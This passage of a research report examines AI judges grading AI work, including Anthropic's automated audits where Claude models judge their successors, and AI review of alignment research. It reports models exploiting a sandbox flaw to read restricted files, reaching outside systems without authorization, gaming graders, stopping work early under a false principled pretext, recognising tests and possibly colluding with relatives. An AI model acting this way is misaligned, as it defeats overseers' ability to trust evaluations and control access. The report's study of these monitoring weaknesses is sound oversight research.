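Since the same five models wrote and chose the texts, the results form a grid like those described earlier, and Żatuchin used the additive model to look for an own-model premium. The premium was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. The pooled premium was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), and 17 of the 120 possible ways of assigning judges to writers gave one at least as large. The model that wrote a set of AI texts was also the one that chose them most often in only 4 of the 15 sets.

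Żatuchin does not treat every choice as a separate piece of evidence, because a model's choices vary together from run to run. In three runs of the same test, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. If every choice had been counted separately, the pooled premium would have appeared highly significant.

This null result doesn't rule out a small premium. According to simulations, the pooled test would have detected a true premium of five points 97% of the time, but it could easily have missed one below about three. For films alone, the interval reaches 12 points, so a larger premium remains possible. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the newer models that ranked medical answers did favor their own work, although every answer in that task came from an AI. Żatuchin's company, Rankfor.AI, sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and its business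 depends partly on whether those systems share one taste. Żatuchin declares this interest, and anyone can recompute the figures from the public counts.

Still, the models' preference for their own text was small compared with the gap between models and people. On average, the models chose AI-written product descriptions 78.8% of the time when they had written the text themselves and 77.5% when another model had. Using a judge from another company would have removed about one point of the preference. The gap between models and people on GPT-4's descriptions was 41 to 59 points, depending on the model.

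A shared taste for AI-written text doesn't change how judges rank candidate responses that are all AI-written and equally typical of AI prose, because they all get the same bonus. It matters when human and AI texts compete, for example when a judge decides which documents or example answers to keep as training data. It also matters when some of a policy's responses are more typical of AI prose than others. In that case, an outside judge would probably reward the same responses as the policy developer's own judge.

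### How far the taste extends

AI judges treat newer models' writing similarly. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used 100 short stories by people, collected from a Reddit forum, and 20 by each of five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. The judge was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so none of the stories came from the judge or a related model. It rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without seeing the authors' names. On six of these, including originality and overall creativity, it gave every AI story a perfect score.

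The 115 human readers saw little difference between the two groups. They rated the AI stories 0.15 points higher for novelty, while Llama rated them 0.70 points higher. For fluency, the gap was 0.19 points for the human readers and 0.57 for Llama. For overall creativity, both gaps were about 0.1, and Llama's was significant only because nearly all its scores were at the top of the scale.

The study used one judge and about two human ratings per story. Readers may also have a preference that the human figures don't show. More than 90% of them were native Italian speakers, and Gemini translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read those stories in Italian was comparing AI prose with AI prose.

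Another experiment found no such taste. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used *Exercises in Style*, Raymond Queneau's 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them, and 13 models and 556 people chose the version that better fit the style. Without labels, the models picked GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time and the people picked it 55.3% of the time. In a second experiment, with 14 models as both writers and judges, the models picked the unlabeled AI version 54.5% of the time.

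The task may explain the difference. Judges were asked how well a text fit a given style, which gave them something definite to check, and the human texts came from a celebrated author whose work the models may have seen in training. Either way, AI judges do not always prefer AI text, and their preference was largest when they had little else to base a choice on, as with two descriptions of the same product.

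### Agreement among judges, distance from people

Drift is a growing distance, over rounds of training or selection, between what is rewarded and what informed people would approve. If r(x, y) is the reward for a response and h(x, y) is informed human approval on the same scale, the overrating in round t is

D(t) = average of [ r(x, y) − h(x, y) ] over the policy's responses in round t,

and the policy drifts if D(t) keeps growing. A judge that is always half a point too generous causes no drift.

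Drift and the sharpening described in the previous section can occur separately. A model that settles on one of two equally good styles has lost variety, but people would approve of its answers as much as before. Conversely, if every judge rewarded ornate writing, ten companies' models could all become more ornate than readers like while each kept a varied style. Measures of variety would not detect this drift.

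Comparing the judges with one another would not detect it either. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of three unrelated parts: human approval, with variance 1; a taste that all the judges share, with variance 1 before it is multiplied by some weight; and the judge's own quirks, with variance 0.5.

| Weight of the shared taste | Correlation between two judges | Correlation between a judge and people |
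|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.43 |

As the judges' shared taste for AI-written text influences their verdicts more, they agree more with each other and less with people. A developer who checked only whether the judges agreed with each other would think the judges were improving.

Real judges show part of this pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the four judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For ratings of assistant replies, agreement was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer,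 about twice as many as independent errors would produce.

This does not yet show a shared taste, since noisy human labels or equally strict judges would have the same effect. Six of the seven sets had several human raters. On four of them, the judges matched the label at least as well as one rater matched the others. The clear exception was a set of essays by language learners, where agreement was 0.18 for the judges and 0.50 for the raters. A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, was about as accurate on those essays as the raters, so judges trained differently do not necessarily share this weakness.

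AI judges sometimes differ from people in opposite directions. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI answers in global health, found GPT-5 much harsher than the human evaluators, Gemini 2.5 Pro much more lenient and Claude fairly close to them. These differences in strictness are easy to notice and correct, but a liking for certain phrases that all the judges share is harder to find because no judge stands out from the others.

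These comparisons were also each made at a single point in time, so they don't measure drift. Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, came closer by testing several versions of GPT. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), he started with a plain text about a man walking down a rainy street and replaced its words with increasingly far-fetched ones. Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rated near-nonsense highly for literary quality, including a passage that ended "Photons whispering prayers". Heilig warns that companies could pass such a taste from version to version by using models to judge each other's work. The taste's persistence across versions is consistent with that explanation, but the models may instead have learned it from similar data. The article mentions no human ratings of the same sentences, and the philosopher Henry Shevlin told the news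 agency AFP that people may not be so different.

The evidence that models' writing is converging is also disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the earlier paper mostly tested whether answers to the same question were more alike than answers to unrelated questions. Nobody had collected human answers to show how much similarity is normal. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the convergence is real.

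The clearest cases of drift from human standards are therefore still those in the previous section, such as GPT-4's rising scores for translations that a human grader did not find improved, and they involve only one model or one judge. It is reasonable to infer that drift would also occur across a group of judges from different companies, since they share tastes and errors, but these studies did not follow such a group over several rounds of training.

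### Which people should a judge agree with?

Departing from human judgment is not always a fault, because people have biases of their own, including one about AI. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), online workers compared human and AI versions of reworded encyclopedia text, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. They chose the human summary 45.0% of the time without labels, 60.8% with correct labels and 23.5% with the labels swapped. The other two tasks gave similar results. Human raters who know or suspect that a text is AI-written may mark it down for that reason alone.

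Authorship labels sway models too, and more than they sway people. In Haverals and Martin's study, swapping the labels changed how often people chose GPT-4's text by 13.7 points, compared with 34.3 points for models. One of the styles bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Models chose that version 29% of the time when it was labeled as AI-written and 64% when it was labeled as human-written, while people chose it less often when they thought a human had written it. Telling judges who wrote each text would therefore replace a preference for AI prose with a larger bias against it.

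The label bias does not explain the product result, because the assistants were not told which text was AI-written. They might still have guessed. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), most readers had a hunch about which of two scientific texts was AI-assisted, but were not very sure. They tended to find the AI-assisted version clearer and more exciting, and disagreed about which version was more trustworthy.

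Such disagreement among people is common, and it limits how closely any judge can match them. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the AI judge did better on items where they agreed more. But the nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967, so their differences cannot explain much of a gap between their scores and a judge's.

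A judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other and still misrepresent them. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, found this with a DeepSeek judge. The judge rated the best models too high and the worst too low, which strengthened its correlation with human ratings, but its scores did not reflect the range of human opinion.

For some questions, untrained raters are the right standard. If a product description is meant to appeal to shoppers, their preferences are the measure of success, and a model that disagrees with a large blind sample of them is wrong. Untrained raters are therefore enough to test Laurito and colleagues' argument about products, but the sample must be much larger than six people.

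Other questions need expert raters. When an AI sat the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, the AI graders in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) largely agreed with the official committee about the style of the answers, but they missed many of the legal weaknesses the committee found and gave higher marks. Laypeople might have missed those weaknesses too, so comparing the graders with untrained raters could have made the graders look better than they were. AI judges can meet an expert standard when the criteria are clear. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), they agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

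Expert behavior does not always settle the matter. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided the same legal cases as a group of human judges and followed precedent more accurately than they did. Its decisions resembled those of students, whom most people would not consider qualified to be judges. Whether the human judges were making errors or exercising good sense when they departed from precedent depends on what a judge is for. Answering that question requires considered judgment, meaning what people would conclude with enough time and knowledge, after hearing the arguments on both sides.

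Showing that AI feedback causes drift also requires comparison with considered human judgment, made without authorship labels. Otherwise, a policy would count as drifting if it corrected a popular misconception, but not if it learned to please hurried raters. Considered judgment is expensive to collect, and no study described here used it to measure a judge's preference for AI prose across successive rounds.

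Human standards can also change. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people who worked with a biased AI became more biased themselves, whereas a chain of people judging whether faces looked sad or happy did not amplify the initial bias. If readers come to like AI prose because they see so much of it, new human ratings will be closer to those of AI judges, even if the judges have not changed. To tell whether human standards or the AI judges have changed, a developer would need to keep some older texts with their original ratings and have people rate them again.

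## When models review their relatives and successors

Developers now use their existing models to do much of the work of testing a new model before release. The existing models question the new model, grade its behavior and check the report that describes it. The judge is therefore a relative of the model it judges, often its immediate predecessor, and its verdicts inform the decision to release. Anthropic describes how it does this in its system cards, the public reports on abilities and risks that accompany its models.

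### The automated behavioral audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test that involves three models: an investigator, a judge and the new model, which is the target. The investigator receives one of about 1,300 scenario descriptions, most written by people, and probes how the target behaves in that situation. It can write the target's instructions, play the user, make up tools and their results, insert earlier replies in the target's name, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. In some sessions the target works on a real but isolated computer, sometimes with a copy of Anthropic's code. The judge then scores the target's behavior on several dozen qualities, such as deceiving users, helping with fraud and trying to preserve itself.

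By September, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared, the audit had grown to about 2,100 scenarios and 4,100 investigations per model. The judge scores every investigation on nearly every quality, producing well over 100,000 scores per model. Experts read only hundreds of transcripts across the whole assessment, so they don't check most of the judge's scores.

Mythos 5, the previous model in the same line, was the judge in that audit. It was also one of the two investigators, and the other was a version of it without the usual safeguards. Mythos 5 later reviewed the written assessment too. Several checks by one model protect less than they seem to. If two judges each miss 10% of serious faults, only 1% get past both when their weaknesses are unrelated, but 10% do when their weaknesses are identical.

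There is some evidence that Mythos 5 did not favor itself. It was one of the models it scored, and it rated itself worse on overall misaligned behavior than both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, another recent Claude model. Any leniency toward itself was therefore too small to put it ahead. We cannot tell from the scores how much further behind an outside judge would have placed it.

Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios. Comparing Claude models with one another also cancels any leniency the judge shows to all of them equally, just as a uniform bonus cancels in GRPO training. But whether a new model is safe enough to release depends on absolute levels. If every Claude model had a fault that Claude judges overlook, the scores would look steady from one release to the next.

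The card lists seven possible blind spots of the audit, including very long sessions, groups of agents working together and languages other than English. None concerns the judge, although Anthropic separately tests for one kind of judge bias.

### Claude's review of the assessment

Both cards contain a section in which a Claude model reviews the alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader analysis from August, has a similar section.

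For the system cards, the reviewing model receives a near-final draft and access to many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, where staff held most of the relevant discussion. It can also direct subagents, helper models that each investigate one matter. Anthropic asks it to assess whether the draft misrepresents anything material or omits important concerns, and to write a short opinion that Anthropic can publish. Anthropic also sets limits, such as not disclosing commercially sensitive information or drawing attention to ways of misusing the model.

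The reviewer compares the draft with what staff have told each other, but does not test the new model. It can therefore catch a concern that Anthropic left out of the draft, but is unlikely to catch one that everyone at Anthropic missed.

Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, reviewed the draft for Opus 4.8. It found no false statements and called the draft "broadly accurate", the same phrase its instructions had used for what Anthropic wanted. It also made three criticisms:

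- During training, Opus 4.8 had increasingly speculated about how a grader would score its work. The draft concluded that this had not affected its outward behavior. Mythos Preview wanted a clearer acknowledgment that no test had looked specifically for attempts to game training.
- Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a principled limit. Mythos Preview thought the draft should connect this habit more explicitly with evidence from inside the model, which suggested awareness of the shortcut.
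- One claim concerned behavior late in training. Mythos Preview recommended confirming that someone had checked it on the version Anthropic was about to release.

In its published reply, Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming. It did not discuss the other two points.

In September, Mythos 5 reviewed the Mythos 5.1 draft and found it accurate but objected to some omissions. An outside partner had caught Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, exploiting a flaw in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to read restricted files. Internally, staff had grouped this incident with two other observations that the draft covered only in aggregate. Mythos 5 also noted that the draft omitted an audit result that was within the margin of error and left some gaps off its list of blind spots, such as thin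 coverage of some rare but serious behaviors.

Anthropic replied that it needed third-party approval to describe the two other observations and that it considered both less concerning than the sandbox incident. It also said such testing is inherently limited for rare behaviors, because no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well.

These reviews gave readers information that the drafts lacked. In the September case, the reviewer was also asking for fuller disclosure about a fault of its own. The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, had used the same exploit. This is weak evidence against the idea that a model will cover up for its successor.

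However, outsiders can't repeat the check because the internal record is private. The result can also depend heavily on what the reviewer reads. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had to tell the reviewer to avoid earlier reviews, because without that instruction Claude found its review of the previous system card and wrote a very similar one. Anthropic describes the procedure as experimental.

### Telling the grader that Claude was the author

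Claude models grade many transcripts of other Claude models, so Anthropic tests whether they grade those transcripts more leniently than others. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes the method. A weaker model produces artificial transcripts in which an AI agent carries out tasks. In some, the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. The grader then scores the safety of the agent's behavior from 0 to 10.

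What changes is the stated author. The grader learns either that Claude produced the transcript or that another frontier model did, and Anthropic measures

average score when labeled "Claude" − average score when labeled as another AI.

A result of zero means the label made no difference on average, and a positive result means the grader was more lenient toward transcripts labeled as Claude's. A "Haiku-class" model, from Anthropic's line of small models, actually wrote every transcript, and it was not one of the models tested.

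The test has four variants, which differ in whether the grader's instructions include a reminder that it is Claude and whether it can reason before giving a score. The table combines results from the three cards.

| Grader | Extra credit for transcripts labeled "Claude" |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially after a reminder that it is Claude |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
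| Sonnet 4.6 | Between Haiku 4.5 and the two Opus models, noticeable in three of the four variants |
| Mythos Preview (an earlier version) | Less than 0.1 points, not significant |
| Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 points, statistically significant |
| Opus 4.8 | None measurable in any variant |
| Mythos 5.1 | Slight |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the first model since Opus 4.7 to show this bias. That implies Mythos 5 did not show it, so the bias probably had little effect on the audit that Mythos 5 judged. It matters more for any later audit that Mythos 5.1 judges.

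Anthropic regards even the 0.4 points for Opus 4.7 as relatively small on a ten-point scale. But this is an average over good and bad transcripts, and the effect could be larger on the bad ones, where leniency does the most harm. Suppose one transcript in five contains an unacceptable action, and the label changes only those transcripts' scores. An average gain of 0.4 points overall would then mean an average gain of 2 points on the bad transcripts, enough to turn a 3 into a 5. The effect is likely to be at least somewhat larger on bad transcripts, because those with no misconduct should already score too near the top to rise much. The gap on the bad transcripts alone would be more informative.

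The measure also cannot distinguish a bonus for Claude from a penalty for other models. Such a penalty made up most of the label effect that Chae and colleagues found. It would distort a comparison between Claude and a rival's model, but it would not affect an audit that covers only Claude models. A bonus for Claude would make all the models in that audit look safer than they are.

### What a change of label leaves out

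Anthropic said it was worried that a Claude grader might be lenient "in the event that it recognizes the target model as itself", or as a relative with the same quirks. In the test, Anthropic gave the grader a statement about the author instead of relying on recognition, to separate the effect of the label from the grader's ability to identify its own work unaided. This makes the result easy to interpret, but also removes most other causes of favoritism.

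Both labels go with the same kind of transcript from the same author, so a grader that overrates familiar wording does so under either label, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect. The Haiku-class author was presumably a Claude model too, so a grader that was far too lenient toward anything that sounded or behaved like Claude could overrate every transcript in the test and still show a difference of zero.

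Other research gives reason to expect some favoritism even without labels. Awuni and colleagues found that the judges they tested gave answers from their own model families 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points of extra support. The judges of the medical answers also favored their relatives without seeing any names.

Those studies were about the quality of ordinary answers, so their figures do not apply directly to safety verdicts. A judge could easily prefer a related model's writing and still notice that the model had deleted a user's files. Familiar wording probably affects the verdict more in unclear cases, such as when the judge must decide whether an agent's explanation of a mistake was candid or evasive.

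A misunderstanding shared by the agent and its judge could do more damage. In the coding study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 was far more likely to miss faults in its own programs than in those of unrelated models. Similarly, an agent might take a vague remark from the user as permission to delete old records. A judge that interpreted the remark the same way would conclude that the agent had followed instructions, and would report nothing. The label test cannot detect this, because the judge would give the same verdict whoever it thought the author was.

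The judge and the target may also share values. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in another test, which measures how well its models follow Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how they should behave. A version of Opus 4.6 graded about 1,000 conversations per model on 15 dimensions. Mythos Preview beat all earlier models on eight of them and was statistically tied with the best on the rest. Anthropic cautioned that a model that reasons about situations as its grader does may score well for reasons unrelated to the constitution. It did not think the grader's biases explained much of the result, and cited an earlier test of self-preference in Claude graders. But if that test, like the later ones, varied only the label, it provides little evidence of whether a grader rewards reasoning that resembles its own.

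Clear criteria can make up for some of this. For example, the audit checks whether a model accepts claims of authority it cannot verify. Mythos 5, as judge, found that Mythos 5.1 did this more than Opus 5 did and about as much as Mythos 5 itself. It could therefore recognize a fault it shared, probably because the audit names and defines that fault. The audit also has a broad category for misaligned behavior, where the judge has to rely more on its own idea of what is wrong.

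The audit also looks for "self-serving bias", meaning subtle special treatment of the model itself or its developer. A definition helps less when the judge and the target agree about what counts as fair. Finke and Casper found that Anthropic's models lean toward the company, and a Claude judge with that leaning might read a slanted answer as balanced.

Deliberate collusion would be especially hard to find with the label test. A grader that meant to protect other Claude models would have a reason to score neutrally whenever it suspected a test, and models can often tell when they are being tested. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to estimate how likely various sessions were to be artificial, the model easily distinguished fully simulated audit sessions from real internal use. It had more trouble with sessions that continued real work on an isolated computer. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 4.8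 pursued coherent dangerous goals, but part of the evidence came from the audit, which relied on other models' verdicts.

### Relatives through training data

A judge can also be related to a model that it helped train. Li and colleagues call the resulting bias "preference leakage" in a paper of that name, presented at ICLR 2026. In their experiments, a strong model wrote answers to prompts, and a smaller model, the student, trained on those answers. The strong model then judged its own student against the student of a different model. Judges tended to favor their own students, even though they had written none of the text they were comparing.

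Comparing verdicts from different judges can reveal such a bias. Suppose one student model learned from GPT and an equally good one learned from Gemini. If the GPT judge picks the GPT student 60% of the time and the Gemini judge picks it 40% of the time, the 20-point gap comes from the judges. Someone who saw only the GPT judge's verdicts would wrongly conclude that the GPT student was better.

Li and colleagues found that judges favored a student model when the judge had written the student's training data, when either the judge or the model that wrote the data had inherited its training from the other, or when both belonged to the same family. The bias was stronger for subjective questions than for questions with clear answers. The judges were poor at identifying their own students' text, so explicit recognition is unlikely to explain the bias. A preference for familiar style fits the results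 better.

This could easily apply to successive models from one company. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training material for Mythos 5.1. If older Claude models wrote some of that data, or supplied AI feedback during training, the successor has learned to produce text that such models rate highly. If an older Claude model then audits the successor, the result may partly measure how well that training worked.

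To keep its Mythos 5.1 assessment separate from training, Anthropic uses different tools, prompts and detailed scenarios in the tests, except where it says otherwise. This keeps the model from having practiced the tests, but the judge in a test could still have the same preferences as a judge in training. A behavior that earned undeserved approval in training could then earn it again in the test.

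### Why developers still use relatives

The strongest practical reason to have models review their relatives is the amount of material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

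Anthropic found the first three cases after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic found the set, which contained the fourth case, while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review them.

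The larger search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or worse severity. This shows that Claude can identify serious misconduct by other Claude models, but it is weaker evidence about how much Claude misses. A search that missed a quarter of such cases would still find all four about 32% of the time, if each were equally hard to spot. All four came from tests built by the same partner, so they may have been unusually alike.

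A company also has practical reasons to use its own models as reviewers. The reviewer of a system card reads internal messages, and some audits use copies of Anthropic's code. A company would have good reason not to send either to a competitor's model. It can also modify its own models in ways it can't modify a rival's closed ones. For the Opus 4.8 audit, one investigator was a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards, which Anthropic expected to be especially good at drawing out misuse. A standard commercial model might refuse to play the part of a user who wants help with a weapon.

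These reasons are stronger for the investigator than for the judge. An investigator that shares the target's blind spots may miss a revealing question, but others can still read whatever it uncovers. A biased judge can dismiss evidence that has already been found. Judging a finished transcript also doesn't require a special version of a model, and many of the audit's scenarios are artificial and contain no confidential material. Anthropic could have an unrelated model score a sample of those transcripts and still keep most of the advantages of using its own.

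Outside critics have also raised problems that changing the judge would not solve. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), focuses on models that realize they are being tested. According to the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's November 2026 model, 43% of its audit transcripts contained internal evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A model with tools for reading the audited model's internal states examined each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence.

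cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does, in either direction or size. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the transcripts themselves are misleading, and a perfectly neutral judge would still give it scores that were too good.

Developers also have discretion in interpreting the scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic's decisions about its official risk thresholds are "a function of vibes". The company gathers data, the new model does somewhat better than the last one, and Anthropic decides whether this crosses a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions turn out well, but disagrees with the one on automated AI research. A judge from another company could make the data more trustworthy, but Anthropic would still decide what they mean for the release.

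## AI judgment of research, including alignment research

Reviewing research is a less definite task than auditing a finished model's behavior, because the reviewer must judge whether an idea is worth pursuing or a result worth believing, and the answer may not emerge for years. AI agents now do some alignment research. If the models that review this work favor AI authors or make the same mistakes, developers could come to rely on safety methods that don't work. Most of the evidence about AI reviewers comes from other sciences.

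### AI judges and working scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They started with 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and extracted the puzzle each one addressed. Twenty-six language models proposed hypotheses about these puzzles, and the preprints' authors rated some of the hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. After exclusions, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained.

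Three AI judges then followed the same instructions. None of their ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the ones the authors had proposed in their papers. DeepSeek-R1's average novelty scores were 7.30 for the AI hypotheses and 6.20 for the human ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's were 6.67 and 4.36.

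The scientists' ratings neither support nor contradict that gap, because they covered only AI hypotheses. The AI hypotheses may have been somewhat more novel, but Gemini's gap was twice as large as DeepSeek's, so the size of the gap reflects the judge at least as much as the hypotheses. Bao and colleagues also trained a fairly small model on the scientists' preferences. It did up to 27% better than leading judge models, so the weak results don't mean that scientific taste is impossible to learn.

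Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, tested newer judges on computer science. They gave 14 models and several research agents the titles and abstracts of a real paper's references and asked each for a research proposal. 105 researchers compared pairs of proposals blind, making more than 6,000 comparisons. When the same 14 models judged the pairs, they agreed with the researchers on overall quality between 59.5% (GPT-4o) and 72.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the time, compared with about 51% for guessing. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, where only three models exceeded 60%.

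The paper concludes that models can't reliably replace expert votes. But the experts agreed with each other only 56.8% of the time on the 3,888 pairs that at least two of them had judged. Those pairs are a subset, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the best models may agree with the experts about as often as the experts agree with each other.

In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent judge, GPT-6 Astra. Three experts scored 72 AI research ideas on six qualities, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores. Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another on only one quality, soundness, which measures whether an idea's core argument holds. If the 0.59 comes from comparing Astra with the three experts' average, it makes Astra look somewhat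 better relative to the experts than it is, because averaging removes noise. A fourth expert's scores would then be expected to have a correlation of about 0.67 with that average.

An AI reviewer can also match human reviewers on one measure and behave very differently from them. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built the AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas for machine learning studies, runs the studies and writes the papers. They tested its Automated Reviewer on papers that a conference had already accepted or rejected. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns below. The human figures come from an experiment at another conference.

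| | Accepted papers it would accept | Rejected papers it would reject | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| Human reviewers | 48% | 83% | 66% |

The Automated Reviewer's accuracy fell to 66% on papers from after its training cutoff, which still matches human reviewers. But it is more likely than they are to accept a bad paper and less likely to reject a good one. Suppose 1,000 papers arrive and 100 of them deserve acceptance. At the rates in the table, human reviewers would accept 48 good papers and 153 bad ones, while the Automated Reviewer would accept 83 good ones and 405 bad ones. When AI agents can write papers far faster than anyone can read them, a reviewer with these error rates lets through a great deal of weak work.

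### How a judge can match experts and still favor AI authors

A test that contains only AI work can't show whether a judge favors AI work in general, because adding the same bonus to every score doesn't change a correlation. GPT-6 Astra wrote all 72 ideas in the InsightPro test, and every proposal in Ideation Arena came from an AI. The Automated Reviewer has a related problem, because Yamada and colleagues checked it against decisions about human papers but then used it to score AI-written ones. They concluded from those scores that newer models write better papers.

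Even a test that mixes human and AI work can miss favoritism. Suppose experts score a large pool of ideas, half written by people and half by AI, and both halves get the same average score. A judge gives the same scores as the experts, except that it adds half a standard deviation to each AI idea. Its scores still have a 0.97 correlation with the experts'. But if a funder picks the top tenth by the judge's scores, about 71% of the winners are AI-written, compared with 50% using the experts' scores.

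InsightPro's published scores hint at such a bonus. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored ideas by Astra and four other models. On average across the research systems tested, Astra rated the soundness of its own ideas 0.37 points higher than Opus did, but rated the soundness of other models' ideas only about 0.05 points higher. For the importance of the problem, the gap between the judges was about half a point whether Astra or another model had written the ideas. Both judges scored Astra's ideas highest, so the same pattern could appear if Astra simply spreads its soundness scores more widely than Opus does. Still, the extra credit was for soundness, where Astra was least able to match the experts.

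Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, looked directly for favoritism. Student teams wrote 70 one-page research proposals, about half of them with AI help. GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the human reviewers' average than a typical individual reviewer's were, differing from it by 0.48 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.57. But GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher than the others, while the human reviewers gave both groups the same average score.

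The evidence for that bias is thin. The difference between GPT-4.1's gap and the human gap narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the teams with and without AI mostly worked on different questions. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. The study is more useful for showing that close agreement and favoritism can occur together.

AI judges can also be strongest at assessing the qualities that AI authors are best at producing. For *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals using only pre-2026 literature, and the researchers compared these with what human scientists published that year. In a blind review of a sample, experts found the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. AI judges assess presentation well but are poor at judging whether an idea will succeed. Those in the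 student study came closest to people's judgments on detail and clarity and had more trouble with feasibility, as in Ideation Arena. Such a judge would reward AI proposals for their polish and fail to identify many that are unlikely to work. It could do so without any information about the author, as with the product descriptions and abstracts that models preferred.

### The case for and against automating alignment research

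In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that it is crucial to use the labor of advanced AI systems to make AI safer. The follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives the main reason. If AI greatly speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, they will probably run out of time. Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating the work safely, but names evaluation as one of the main things that could go wrong, because training and testing can't make agents do good alignment research if nobody can tell it from bad.

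Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they set aside scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, and argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment that a new model is safe.

Combined with the evidence on favoritism, the worry becomes an argument made up of five claims. First, people can't easily check some of the results of alignment research. Second, agents produce so much of this research that AI has to review it. Third, the AI reviewers share preferences and errors with the agents whose work they review. Fourth, choosing work by the reviewers' scores therefore favors work they overrate. Fifth, the chosen work shapes the next models, which do and review more of the research. The conclusion depends on all five claims, and there is a serious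 objection to each.

### Can people check the results cheaply?

Often they can, because a program can score the outcome. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 report from Anthropic, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem of this kind: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered",

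PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score),

where the best possible score is what the student reaches when trained on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it has lost nothing by having a weak one.

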